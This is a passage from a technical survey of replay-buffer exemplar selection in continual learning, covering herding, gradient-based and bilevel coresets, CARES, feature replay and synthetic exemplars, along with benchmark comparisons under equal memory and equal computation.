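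iCaRL lists each class's exemplars in the order it picked them, and when new classes arrive and old classes have to give up slots, it deletes from the end of every list. The learner can't recompute the class mean at that point because the rest of the class's data is gone, but the first exemplars on the list, however many are kept, were chosen to approximate it. Selection happens once per class, and picking $m$ exemplars from $n$ images takes one pass of every image through the network and roughly $m\times n$ distance calculations, or 100,000 for 200 out of 500.

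Herding suits iCaRL because iCaRL classifies a new image by finding the class whose exemplars have the nearest average features. The case for herding is weaker for a network that classifies with an ordinary output layer, since two sets of examples can have the same mean and very different spreads. The features also change as the network keeps learning. iCaRL stores images rather than features so that it can recompute the averages, but it does not reselect the images.

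### Gradient diversity

Two images with similar features can still pull the weights in different directions, for example if their labels differ. Gradients capture this. Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, a method known as GSS, start from the requirement that learning a new example should not raise the loss on any old one. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the new example and $g_i$ the gradient on old example $i$. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g$ changes the loss on example $i$ by about $-\eta\langle g,g_i\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The requirement is therefore

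$$\langle g,g_i\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{for every old example } i$$

or, in geometric terms, that the two gradients are at most 90 degrees apart.

Each old example in this way rules out half of all possible directions for $g$. A buffer keeps only some of the examples, so it allows some updates that the full data would rule out. The aim of GSS is to keep the examples that leave the smallest allowed region. The size of such a region is hard to compute in many dimensions, so Aljundi and colleagues minimise the total cosine similarity between the stored gradients instead:

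$$\min_{\mathcal M}\;\sum_{i\in\mathcal M}\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal M}\cos\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the buffer and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the angle between the gradients of stored examples $i$ and $j$. Minimising the sum is the same as maximising the variance of the gradients' directions. Suppose a model has two weights and three old examples have gradients at 0, 10 and 90 degrees. The directions allowed by all three lie between 0 and 90 degrees. Keeping the examples at 0 and 90, whose cosine similarity is 0, leaves that region unchanged. Keeping those at 0 and 10, whose similarity is 0.98, would widen the region to 170 degrees.

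One version of GSS collects new examples in a second small buffer, pools them with the stored ones and searches for the best subset by integer quadratic programming. This requires the gradient of every example in the pool and becomes slow for large buffers. A greedy version computes gradients only for the new example and a few random stored ones. It gives the new example a score $c$, which is 1 plus the highest cosine similarity between its gradient and any of theirs. Once the buffer is full, it discards the new example if $c$ is 1 or more. Otherwise, it draws a stored example with probability proportional to that example's score $C$, and replaces it with the new one with probability $C/(C+c)$. With $C=1.5$ and $c=0.5$, the chance of replacement is 75%.

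A rule that favours examples with unusual gradients may also favour mislabelled ones, since a photograph of a cat labelled "lorry" probably has a very unusual gradient. Aljundi and colleagues leave outliers out of their analysis.

### Gradient matching

GSS also ignores how common each kind of example is. Suppose three examples have the gradient (1, 0) and a fourth has (0, 1), for a total of (3, 1). GSS would keep one example of each kind, and ordinary replay would give both the same influence. Gradient matching can keep the same two examples but weight them 3 and 1, which reproduces the total exactly. Like herding, it is designed to preserve an aggregate of the full data, in this case the total gradient used for training.

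Finding the best weighted subset of a given size is NP-hard. *GCR* (2021), by Tiwari and colleagues, and Balles, Zappella and Archambeau (2022), in *Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning*, both use a greedy method called orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Compute the residual, which is the target gradient minus the weighted sum of the chosen examples' gradients.
2. Add the example whose gradient has the largest inner product with the residual.
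3. Refit the weights of all chosen examples by least squares.
4. Repeat until the subset is full.

The two methods measure gradients at different network weights. GCR uses the current weights, so its gradients are relevant to the current model, but they change whenever the weights change. The learner can't recompute them for examples it has deleted, so in later rounds the buffer has to represent all the old data. GCR also divides the budget among the classes and stores the network's old outputs along with the examples.

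Balles and colleagues measure gradients at three to ten random initial settings of the network's weights. Since these settings never change, the learner can add up the gradients of all the data it has seen and keep the exact total after deleting the data. At each update, it looks for a subset of the old buffer and the new data whose gradients match this total. However, an untrained network may respond to the data quite differently from a trained one. To justify using untrained weights, Balles and colleagues cite neural tangent kernel theory, which describes networks so wide that their initial gradients largely determine the course of training. Ordinary networks fit that description only roughly.

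Gradients also take up a lot of memory. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11.7 million weights, so the full gradient for one example takes about 47 megabytes, while a CIFAR-100 image takes 3 kilobytes. Balles and colleagues shrink each gradient to 1,000 numbers with a random projection that preserves inner products on average. For 50,000 images and ten sets of network weights, the result is still 500 million numbers, or 2 gigabytes. Computing them takes about as long as ten passes of training. The time for matching pursuit grows with the cube of the coreset's size, and they ran it for coresets of up to 10,000 examples. They also push the fitted example weights towards equality to keep a few examples with very large weights from dominating later training.

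### Bilevel coresets

Matching means or gradients is an indirect way to obtain a subset that trains a good model. Borsos, Mutný and Krause (2020), in *Coresets via Bilevel Optimization for Continual Learning and Streaming*, make that goal the objective. Their formulation has one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains a model on the weighted subset:

$$\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

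Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, which is zero for examples outside the coreset. The outer problem looks for the weights, at most $m$ of them above zero, that give this model the lowest loss on all $n$ examples:

$$\min_{w}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\big(\theta^*(w)\big)$$

Unlike a strict coreset, a bilevel coreset only has to work for the model that results from training on it.

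Adding examples one at a time would still be too slow if each candidate required its own training run. Borsos and colleagues instead estimate what a candidate would do. Giving example $k$ a little more weight shifts the trained parameters in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss. The rate at which this lowers the full loss $L$ is

$$\text{score}(k)=\nabla\ell_k(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

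The algorithm starts with a random example and adds the one with the highest score. It then uses gradient descent on the outer problem to readjust the weights of all the chosen examples, computes new scores, and repeats these steps until it has $m$ examples. Borsos and colleagues call the derivative behind the score an implicit gradient, because it accounts for the effect of the weights on the trained model without a formula for that model.

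The four numbers from the herding example, 0, 1, 2 and 9, show the difference. Let the model be a single number $z$ and the loss its squared distance to each data point, so that the best $z$ is the mean, 3. If the algorithm starts with the point 2, the trained model is $z=2$. At that value, $H$ is 2, the derivative of the full loss is −8, and the scores of 0, 1 and 9 are −16, −8 and 56. The algorithm adds 9, which has the highest score. Weighting 2 and 9 in the ratio 6 to 1 then gives $z=3$, the same model as training on all four points. Herding's first two picks, 2 and 1, have a mean of 1.5.

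For real networks, $H$ is too large to invert directly, because it has as many rows and columns as the network has weights. Even with an iterative approximation, each adjustment of the coreset weights takes about a minute for a ResNet-18 on a GPU, and building a coreset takes many adjustments.

Borsos and colleagues therefore choose the coreset with a simpler stand-in model. A kernel method predicts the output for an input from its similarity to each stored example, so it has about as many parameters as the coreset has examples, rather than millions. They measure similarity with the neural tangent kernel of the network's architecture. This makes each adjustment about 200 times faster, though computing the kernel takes extra time.

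Each adjustment now takes time that grows with the cube of the coreset's size, and each added example requires further adjustments. Borsos and colleagues put the practical limit at about 500 examples and suggest adding several at a time to go beyond it. Their proof that the greedy method converges assumes a convex outer problem, as in a simple form of linear regression. For neural networks the method is a heuristic, and it also depends on the same examples being useful for both the kernel model and the network.

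### Selection by probabilities

The bilevel method's search over discrete subsets takes a lot of computation. The algorithm in *Probabilistic Bilevel Coreset Selection* replaces this search by giving each example a probability of inclusion. It samples subsets, trains a model on each to convergence, and adjusts the probabilities according to how well the models perform, so it needs no implicit gradient.

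Hao, Ji and Liu object in *Bilevel Coreset Selection in Continual Learning* that this calculation leaves out how the trained model depends on the probabilities. The objection seems mistaken, because once the algorithm has drawn a subset, the model trained on it no longer depends on the probabilities, and averaging over draws accounts for their effect on which subset is drawn. They also criticize the method for assuming that every training run finds the exact minimum. This criticism is sounder, since the assumption is unrealistic for a deep network.

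Their own algorithm, BCSR, learns a set of weights $w$ that are non-negative and sum to 1. It keeps the inner problem of Borsos and colleagues and adds a term to the outer one:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i\big(\theta^*(w)\big)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb E_z\big[(w+\delta z)_{[i]}\big]$$

The subscript $[i]$ marks the $i$-th largest entry, so the new term adds up the $K$ largest weights. Their sum reaches its maximum of 1 only when all other weights are zero, so the term favours solutions with $K$ examples without imposing a hard limit. The random noise $\delta z$ smooths the term enough that gradient methods can optimize it.

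BCSR runs on each small batch of data as it arrives. It copies the current network, trains the copy for a few steps on the weighted batch, estimates how each weight affects the loss on the whole batch, and updates the weights. After several rounds, it treats the weights as probabilities and draws $K$ examples for the buffer. Because it doesn't build the subset one example at a time, it can use the network itself instead of a kernel model. It still needs second derivatives, but it takes a few steps of gradient descent on a quadratic problem instead of inverting $H$.

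BCSR selects examples one batch at a time, so it can't check whether an example duplicates one it chose from an earlier batch. When a new task arrives and older tasks have to give up slots, BCSR deletes their examples at random, so the buffer keeps only a random subset of the examples it selected for each old task.

In *Coreset Selection via Reducible Loss in Continual Learning*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from the same bilevel problem but rank examples by reducible loss, which is the loss of the model being trained minus the loss of a separately trained "holdout" model. A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss under both models, so it ranks low.

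### Coverage in a frozen feature space

These methods use gradients and losses from the network being trained, so they have to recompute them as the network changes. CARES, by Shanbhag and colleagues, instead selects examples using features from a separate pretrained encoder whose weights never change, without using the learner's predictions or gradients.

During a task, CARES collects new examples in a temporary pool and uses reservoir sampling to limit the pool's size. To update the buffer, it combines the old buffer with the pool and computes a unit-length feature vector for each candidate. It then divides the buffer's $K$ slots as evenly as possible among the classes. With 100 slots and 15 classes, each class gets six, and the ten classes with the most candidates get a seventh. A class with fewer candidates than slots keeps all its candidates.

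Within each class, CARES first scores candidates by how crowded their surroundings are. Let $r_i$ be the distance from candidate $i$ to its $\kappa$-th nearest neighbour, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these distances. The density score is

$$s_i=\exp\left(-\frac{(r_i-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It is 1 for a candidate with average surroundings and lower for isolated candidates, which may be noise, and for candidates with many near-duplicates. The number $\kappa$ is the smallest number of neighbours for which a random selection would include at least one of them with a chosen probability, called the coverage target. For a selection of 10 examples out of 100 and a target of 90%, $\kappa$ is 20.

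CARES then chooses a subset $S$ to maximise

$$F(S)=\sum_{i}\max_{j\in S}\big[s_j\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big]$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of candidate $i$ and sim is the cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero. Operations researchers call this kind of objective facility location, after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Each candidate counts as covered to the extent that it resembles some chosen example with a good density score. CARES picks examples greedily and always adds the one that increases $F$ most.

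Suppose a class has 50 nearly identical images and one that is unlike all the others. Picking one of the 50 raises $F$ by almost 50, and picking a second would add almost nothing. Without the density score, the odd image would be picked next, because it would add 1. But its distance to its neighbours is far above average, so its density score is close to zero and CARES gains very little from including it.

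CARES only has to pass each candidate through the encoder once and compare candidates of the same class, but it depends on a pretrained encoder that suits the data. If the encoder's features don't clearly capture an important distinction, such as one between two kinds of skin lesion, the coverage measured with them will be misleading. Reservoir sampling fills the temporary pool, so the pool can also miss a very rare class before the equal split can protect it.

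### Storing old outputs along with the inputs

All these rules choose among raw examples, and the simplest buffer stores each example with its label. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) presents dark experience replay, which also stores the network's logits, the raw scores for each class before conversion into probabilities. For a photograph of a cat, logits of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "lorry" correspond to probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. The logits show that the network scored "dog" well above "lorry", which the label "cat" does not record.

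In later training, the loss on new data gets an extra term that penalises changes in the logits of replayed examples:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{(x,z)\sim M}\big[\|z-h_\theta(x)\|^2\big]$$

Here $z$ is the stored vector of logits, $h_\theta(x)$ the network's present logits and $M$ the buffer. Reservoir sampling selects which examples to keep, and the method records each example's logits as it enters the buffer, when the network may have only half learned the task. iCaRL also trains the network to reproduce old outputs, but takes those outputs from the finished model at the end of each task. Buzzega and colleagues found that logits from the middle of training did no harm in practice, but they are a problem when the data changes suddenly, because the network's first logits for a new kind of example still reflect the earlier tasks. A variant called DER++ therefore also keeps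 the label and adds the ordinary classification loss on a second batch from the buffer.

The logits take little room. With 100 classes, they add 400 bytes to a CIFAR-100 image of 3,072 bytes.

### Storing features

Shrinking or compressing the images makes room for more of them but loses some detail. A learner can also store what the network computes from an image instead of the image. *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning* (Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues, 2019) describes latent replay, which saves the outputs of one of the network's middle layers, called activations, and later feeds them back in at the same layer. Replayed examples therefore skip the layers below that point. In one of the paper's settings, a batch of 128 contains 21 new images and 107 replayed examples, so only the 21 pass through the whole network. The goal was to train on a smartphone in nearly real time.

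The method has the same problem that led iCaRL to store images. If the lower layers keep learning, the stored activations no longer match what the network would now compute from the same image, which Pellegrini and colleagues call an aging effect. Their remedy is to slow or stop learning in those layers. In most of their experiments, they froze the lower layers' weights after the first batch but let the normalisation statistics adapt to new data, so some aging remained.

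Replay from a later layer takes less computation, but it leaves less of the network able to learn. In experiments with a small network, replay from one middle layer took 32% of the computation needed for replay from the image, and replay from the last layer before the output took less than 0.03%.

The savings in storage are less certain. An image in these experiments has 49,152 values and its middle-layer activations have 32,768, which Pellegrini and colleagues count as a reduction to 66%. But a colour value fits in one byte, while an activation usually takes four, so without further compression the activations would need more than twice the space of the uncompressed image.

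*Memory Efficient Continual Learning for Edge-Based Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025) compresses stored features with 8-bit quantisation. This method divides the range between the smallest and largest values into equal steps and stores each value as the number of its nearest step, in one byte. It also saves the smallest value and the step size once for each set of features, which is enough to restore the values approximately.

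REMIND, by Hayes and colleagues, compresses stored data much further with product quantisation. Its feature map for each image is a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. REMIND cuts each 512-number vector into 32 pieces of 16 numbers. Each piece has its own codebook of 256 typical patterns, built by clustering the features of an initial set of images. REMIND replaces the piece with the one-byte index of the closest pattern. To replay an example, it looks up the patterns, rebuilds an approximate feature map and trains the network's upper layers on it.

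The sizes for one colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels compare as follows.

| Stored form | Bytes per example |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed pixels | 150,528 |
| Feature map, four bytes per number | 100,352 |
| Feature map, one byte per number | 25,088 |
| REMIND's codes | 1,568 |

REMIND can store more than a million examples in the space that 20,000 uncompressed photographs would take. That is close to the whole training set of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs, so at this scale there is little need to choose which examples to keep.

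A network trained with feature replay can only partly adapt to new classes. Hayes and colleagues train the whole network on the first 100 classes of ImageNet and then freeze everything below the replay layer, a little over half of the weights. The network must use these frozen layers for all later classes, however different they are from the first 100. *ACAE-REMIND for Online Continual Learning with Compressed Feature Replay* (2021) identifies this as a main drawback of feature replay. Its method compresses features from an earlier layer, so that more of the network can keep learning. Latent replay is also used beyond classification. For example, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) applies it to image generators.

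### Synthetic exemplars

Exemplars can be artificial. In dataset condensation, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of a few artificial images until they can replace a much larger set of real ones in training. This set of images is then fixed, whereas in generative replay a trained model produces new examples as needed.

Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation*, aim to store as little as one synthetic image per class. Like herding, their method, ProtoCore, targets the average feature vector of a class, which they call its prototype. Herding can only select from existing images to approximate that average. In the example with features 0, 1, 2 and 9, no single example lies at the mean of 3, but an algorithm that can design an image could target 3 exactly.

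ProtoCore computes each class's prototype from the real data, leaving out images that the network misclassifies. It then optimises the synthetic images to minimise the sum of three distances in feature space:

- from each synthetic image to the prototype of its class in the current task;
- from each synthetic image to the synthetic image already stored for that class, if there is one;
- from each synthetic image to a stored copy of the class's real prototype.

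The stored prototype gives ProtoCore a fixed reference when it regenerates images as tasks accumulate. Without it, small errors could build up until an image no longer represented its class. Storing the prototypes takes one extra feature vector per class.

A single image at the centre of a class contains no information about how much the class varies, so replaying it unchanged would teach the network little about where the class ends. ProtoCore therefore perturbs each stored exemplar during training to create variants. How well this works depends on whether the perturbations resemble the real variation within the class, and the learner can't check that once the real images are gone.

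Keeping the buffer small with synthetic images takes more computation and may take more memory elsewhere. The less demanding selection methods need at most a few gradient calculations to choose a real image, while designing a synthetic one takes a whole optimisation run through the network. Nguyen and colleagues write that their approach avoids the generative models of earlier work, but they also describe a pretrained decoder that turns the optimised variables into images. If the learner has to keep that decoder, it counts towards the memory budget and could easily take up more space than the exemplars. Nguyen and colleagues also say the method preserves privacy, but an image designed to match the average features of real people's data still depends on that data.

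## Benchmark experiments: which examples, how many, at what cost

Choosing old examples at random takes almost no computation, so a selection rule has to beat random selection to be worth using. Most experiments give every rule the same number of slots and compare the resulting models' accuracy. Few also give every rule the same amount of computation, and elaborate rules do worse in those experiments.

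### Equal memory

Shanbhag and colleagues compared CARES with older rules on CIFAR-100, which they split into 20 tasks of five classes. Each rule had a buffer of 100 images, an average of one per class. The model, a ResNet-18, trained once on each incoming batch and was given the task at test time. They tested a balanced stream, one in which some classes had far fewer images than others, and one with some wrong labels. The figures are final average accuracies in percent, from three runs.

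| Selection rule | Balanced | Imbalanced | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 58.99 | 44.73 | 58.76 |
| Herding (iCaRL) | 60.74 | 44.25 | 59.70 |
| Gradient matching (GCR) | 58.73 | 44.48 | 58.72 |
| BCSR | 61.60 | 47.30 | 60.70 |
| CARES | 61.59 | 54.88 | 62.12 |

On the balanced stream, BCSR and CARES beat uniform sampling by 2.6 points, while GCR did slightly worse than uniform sampling. The standard deviation of CARES's results was 1.5 points, so differences of about a point mean little. The scores are also this high only because the model was given the task. In a separate test with 200 slots, CARES's models averaged 63.6% when given the task and 9.8% when they had to choose among all 100 classes.

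CARES has a much larger lead on the imbalanced stream, but most of it comes from dividing the buffer equally among the classes. When Shanbhag and colleagues kept the equal division but filled each class's slots at random, accuracy on this stream was 52.89%. Equal division therefore accounts for 8.2 points of CARES's 10.2-point lead over uniform sampling, and careful selection within each class accounts for the other 2. Careful selection added about as much on the balanced stream and almost 3 points with noisy labels.

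On the imbalanced stream, average forgetting by the usual measure was 8.2 points for CARES and 2.2 for BCSR, although CARES's final accuracy was 7.6 points higher. A model that learns the tasks better at first can show more forgetting because it has more accuracy to lose.

Class balance also explains most of the gains from the first bilevel coresets, from 2020. Borsos and colleagues tested them on imbalanced streams, with 200 images from each of the first four tasks and 2,000 from the last.

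| Imbalanced stream | Reservoir sampling | Class-balanced reservoir sampling | Bilevel coreset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 80.6 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 34.0 |

Reservoir sampling with balanced classes achieved about three quarters of the coresets' gain on both datasets. On balanced data, the coresets had a clear advantage only for handwritten digits, where they scored 95.9% with a 100-image buffer, compared with 92.8% for uniform sampling and 94.0% for herding. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 200 slots, the coresets scored 37.6% and uniform sampling 36.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. When the photographs arrived as a stream without task boundaries, the coresets did no better than reservoir sampling.

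CARES's best results are on Tiny-ImageNet, again with 20 tasks and one slot per class. It scored 49.5% on the balanced stream, compared with 44.1% for BCSR and 42.1% for uniform sampling, and it led BCSR by 8.7 points with noisy labels. But CARES selects images with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, the source of Tiny-ImageNet's pictures, so the encoder had probably already learned many of these classes. BCSR and GCR had to get that information from a network still in training. Other pretrained encoders worked about equally well on CIFAR-100, but all of them had learned from large collections of everyday photographs, so these tests don't show how CARES would do on other kinds of images, such as X-rays. Shanbhag and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and CARES's own settings separately for each kind of stream, which favours CARES unless the other rules were tuned the same way.

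They also ran class-incremental tests, with CIFAR-100 in five tasks and 15 runs per method. The figures are again accuracies in percent.

| Method | 200 stored images | 2,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay, random storage | 11.7 | 20.8 |
| GSS | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| GCR | 14.9 | 22.5 |
| Dark experience replay | 10.7 | 24.8 |
| CARES | 14.3 | 25.2 |

With 2,000 slots, GSS scored 4.5 points lower than random storage. Dark experience replay, which chooses its images at random, scored almost the same as CARES. Making the buffer ten times larger raised the accuracy of plain replay by 9 points, about twice the largest gain from any method at a fixed buffer size.

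### Equal computation

Elaborate selection takes time that the learner could spend on training. Shanbhag and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet experiment took 0.39 hours with CARES, about 0.9 hours with GCR (2.3 times as long) and about 2.7 hours with BCSR (6.8 times as long). Choosing 400 of 1,000 images with the 2020 bilevel coreset method took about four minutes.

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) fixed the amount of computation and let the learner store everything. The learner starts with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, and another 1.2 million, from 1,000 new classes, arrive in 20 steps. At each step, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet gets 400 training iterations of 1,500 images each, or 600,000 images in total. This is only a quarter to a half of the store, so the selection rules determine which stored images go into each training batch.

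The computation budget has to include selection. Prabhu and colleagues count a backward pass through the network as twice the work of a forward pass, so a forward pass takes a third of a training iteration. To fill a batch using a compute-heavy selection rule, they run a forward pass on three times as many candidates as they need and keep the best third. This takes as much computation as training on the batch, so these rules get 200 iterations per step, while uniform sampling gets 400.

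The rules that needed extra computation chose images by clustering their features, by the size of their loss, or by how uncertain the model was about them. All of them did worse than uniform sampling, both on ImageNet and on a stream of 580,000 landmark photographs in order of upload. Most rules that needed no extra computation performed about equally well. Drawing equally from every class beat uniform sampling by 2.5 points in one setting. Training only on the latest images made the model forget the original ImageNet classes.

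The budget makes this result likely. A rule that halves the number of training iterations has to make each image about twice as useful, which is hard when the learner can't get through its data even once. With more computation, the lost iterations should matter less. Prabhu and colleagues saw this with distillation, which trains the network to reproduce an older model's outputs. They gave it two thirds of the iterations. On the landmark photographs, distillation was 11.4 points behind plain replay with a budget of 40 iterations per step, but only 3.9 points behind with 400.

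Choosing training batches from a full store also differs from choosing what to store, because a poor batch wastes only one training step, whereas a deleted image cannot be recovered. They need different amounts of computation too. Herding needs only one forward pass per new image, which adds a third to the computation if the learner trains on each image once, but less than 1% if it trains on each image 50 times. The equal-computation argument is therefore strongest for data that the learner sees once, and for rules such as BCSR that run an optimisation at every update. Prabhu and colleagues did not test BCSR, and they left out GSS as unsuitable for their setting.

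Later work supports their finding only indirectly. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, found that a leading method took four to five times as long to train as plain replay and, with most of the old data in memory, was only 1.6 points more accurate. But they compared whole methods and did not give them equal computation. Shanbhag and colleagues measured time but didn't hold it constant. Their results do suggest that selection can be worthwhile if it takes little computation, since CARES took about as long as herding and was more accurate.

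### More stored examples

Cho and colleagues compared plain replay with several more complex methods on CIFAR-100, split into ten class-incremental tasks, with buffers holding from 4% to 100% of the old data. WA rescales the output layer's weights to correct its bias towards new classes. FOSTER doubles the size of the model, and DER (not dark experience replay) enlarges it with every task. The figures are average accuracies in percent over five runs.

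| Images stored per class | Share of old data | Plain replay | WA | DER | FOSTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 48.6 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| 80 | 16% | 63.8 | 66.2 | 70.1 | 67.7 |
| 200 | 40% | 71.6 | 71.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 |
| 400 | 80% | 75.7 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| 500 | 100% | 77.0 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 78.1 |

With 20 images per class, the usual number in this field, plain replay performed much worse than WA, DER and FOSTER. It matched WA with 40% of the old data and DER with 80%, but it never matched FOSTER. The pattern was similar on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where plain replay rose from 50.5% with 20 images per class to 81.1% with 600, while DER rose from 72.0% to 80.5%. Many of the complex methods seem to compensate for a small buffer, and they add little once the buffer is large.

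Each doubling of the buffer adds less accuracy than the one before. Going from 20 to 40 images per class raised the accuracy of plain replay by 8.2 points, and going from 200 to 400 raised it by 4.1. Quadrupling the buffer from 20 to 80 images per class roughly halved the gap to full memory, from 28.4 points to 13.2. Under Peng and colleagues' bound, quadrupling the buffer also roughly halves the error from using a sample, although the match may be a coincidence. The gap closes faster than this with larger buffers because they hold most of the data.

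A large buffer also reduced the loss from splitting the data into more tasks. When Cho and colleagues divided the same 100 classes into 20 tasks instead of ten, plain replay lost 3.9 points with 20 stored images per class and 0.7 with 200.

These gains also reflect extra computation. Cho and colleagues draw training batches from the new data and the buffer together, so a larger buffer makes every pass through the data longer. The last of the ten tasks has 5,000 new images. With 20 stored images for each of the 90 old classes, a pass covers 6,800 images. With 400 per class, it covers 41,000, about six times as many.

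Shanbhag and colleagues replayed the same number of images per step whatever the buffer size. Increasing CARES's buffer from 200 to 1,000 images still raised class-incremental accuracy from 9.8% to 19.9%, so a small buffer benefits from more variety even without more training.

Storing more examples eventually stops helping. In *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) used CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs, and the model had to predict where each was taken. They kept the training budget small and let standard methods store every image. The results were about the same as in an earlier study that limited storage to 40,000 images, or 0.1% of the stream. With so little training, the model couldn't make use of the extra images.

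### Loss of plasticity

As the buffer grows, the model gets worse at learning new tasks. Cho and colleagues found that accuracy on the newest task generally fell as they stored more old data. When they stored all of it, the training loss also fell more slowly than in a network that started each task with fresh weights. Measurements by He and colleagues on Tiny-ImageNet support the same conclusion.

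One likely cause is that new data makes up less of the training. In the last CIFAR-100 task, new images make up 74% of an average batch if the buffer has 20 images per class, but only 12% if it has 400. Cho and colleagues also argue that a large buffer makes the updates smaller because the old and new data pull the weights in similar directions. But gradients that point the same way reinforce each other. If the updates do shrink, the more likely reason is that most of the batch consists of old examples, which have small gradients because the model already fits them.

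Part of the drop in new-task accuracy may come from correcting a bias rather than from a loss of plasticity. With few stored examples, a class-incremental model is biased towards the newest classes, which inflates its accuracy on the newest task. A larger buffer corrects this bias, so accuracy on that task would fall even if the model learned the new classes equally well.

Overall accuracy is better evidence, because a bias towards new classes doesn't raise it. Cho and colleagues compared a model that kept its weights from the previous task with one that started afresh at every task. Both trained on the same new and stored data.

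| Images stored per class | Keeping the old weights | Starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| 100 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| 200 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 300 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 75.7 | 78.9 |

When the buffer holds up to 40% of the old data, starting from the old weights helps, because they contain knowledge that the buffer lacks. At 60% or more, the buffer holds most of that knowledge, and starting from the old weights makes the final model worse. An organisation that can keep most of its data may therefore get a better model by retraining from scratch, if it has enough computing power.

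Cho and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less computation. After a short period of training on a new task, their method finds the 80% of weights with the weakest gradient signals and moves them halfway back to their values before the task. It then averages the weights over the rest of training. With 200 images per class, the method scored 74.5%, compared with 71.6% for plain replay, with about the same training time. With 20 per class, it scored 52.2%, far below WA's 61.3%.

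They describe the partial reset as the step that restores plasticity, which is a little odd, since moving weights towards their old values should make the model more like the old one. In a separate test with 200 images per class, the reset alone scored 70.8%, slightly less than plain replay. Averaging alone scored 72.3%, and the combination scored 73.6%. Averaging seems essential, but it is less clear why adding the reset helps further.

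Another possible remedy is to fix the share of new images in each batch, as Chaudhry and colleagues do. Cho and colleagues object that this would speed up forgetting and take more computation. The plasticity lost in their experiments may therefore depend on how they mix the batches as well as on the size of the buffer.

### Typical and unusual examples

The best examples to keep may also depend on the size of the buffer. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, ranked examples by how far a network has to memorise them. The memorisation score of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

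$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr\big(f(x_i)=y_i\mid i\text{ in the training data}\big)-\Pr\big(f(x_i)=y_i\mid i\text{ left out}\big)$$

where $f$ is the trained network. An ordinary photograph of a cat has a score near zero, because the network can recognise it after training on other cats. If a network gets a strange photograph right 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, the photograph's score is 0.75. High scores are typical of rare cases and of wrong labels, which a network can't infer from other examples.

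Estimating these scores requires training hundreds of networks, so Kozal and colleagues use a substitute that can be recorded during ordinary training: the step after which the network always classifies the example correctly. They use this step because networks tend to learn general patterns early and memorise exceptions late, but it correlates only moderately with the real score.

In a class-incremental test on CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, keeping the most typical examples, those with the lowest scores, gave the best accuracy, at 25.9%. Reservoir sampling gave 22.1%, BCSR 22.8%, and keeping the examples with the highest scores 17.3%. Borsos and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020 on CIFAR-10, where storing the hardest images gave 28.1%, 8 points less than uniform sampling. When only a few images per class can be stored, examples that resemble many others are more useful.

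The advantage of typical examples shrinks as the buffer grows. With 2,000 images, Kozal and colleagues got 42.2% by keeping the lowest-scoring examples and 40.5% by keeping those in the middle of the range. With 5,000 images, a tenth of the dataset, the two choices performed equally well. Keeping only the highest-scoring examples also became less harmful in larger buffers.

The evidence is weak for Kozal and colleagues' conclusion that highly memorised examples become worth storing in large buffers. Reserving a tenth of each task's buffer space for the examples with the highest memorisation scores changed accuracy by between −0.18 and +0.36 points. The largest gains came with 20,000 stored images, but they were smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

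Average accuracy may understate what is lost when a buffer holds only typical examples. With a 500-image buffer filled by reservoir sampling, accuracy on highly memorised training examples dropped sharply within two further tasks, but it stayed high when the learner could train on all the old data. A model with a small buffer may therefore keep most of its average accuracy on a class and still fail on its unusual members.

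### The price of storage and computation

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues compared the cost of storing old data with the cost of training on it, using Google's cloud prices of 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage and $3 per hour for a GPU. CLEAR is a benchmark of real-world photographs that change over time.

| Dataset | Size of the stored data | Storage for one month | One training run |
|---|---|---|---|
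| CIFAR-100 | 10 MB | 0.02 cents | $8–15 |
| CLEAR | 0.4–1.2 GB | 2 cents | $100 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 33 GB | 66 cents | $500 |
| Their own ImageNet stream | 400 GB | $10 | $35 |

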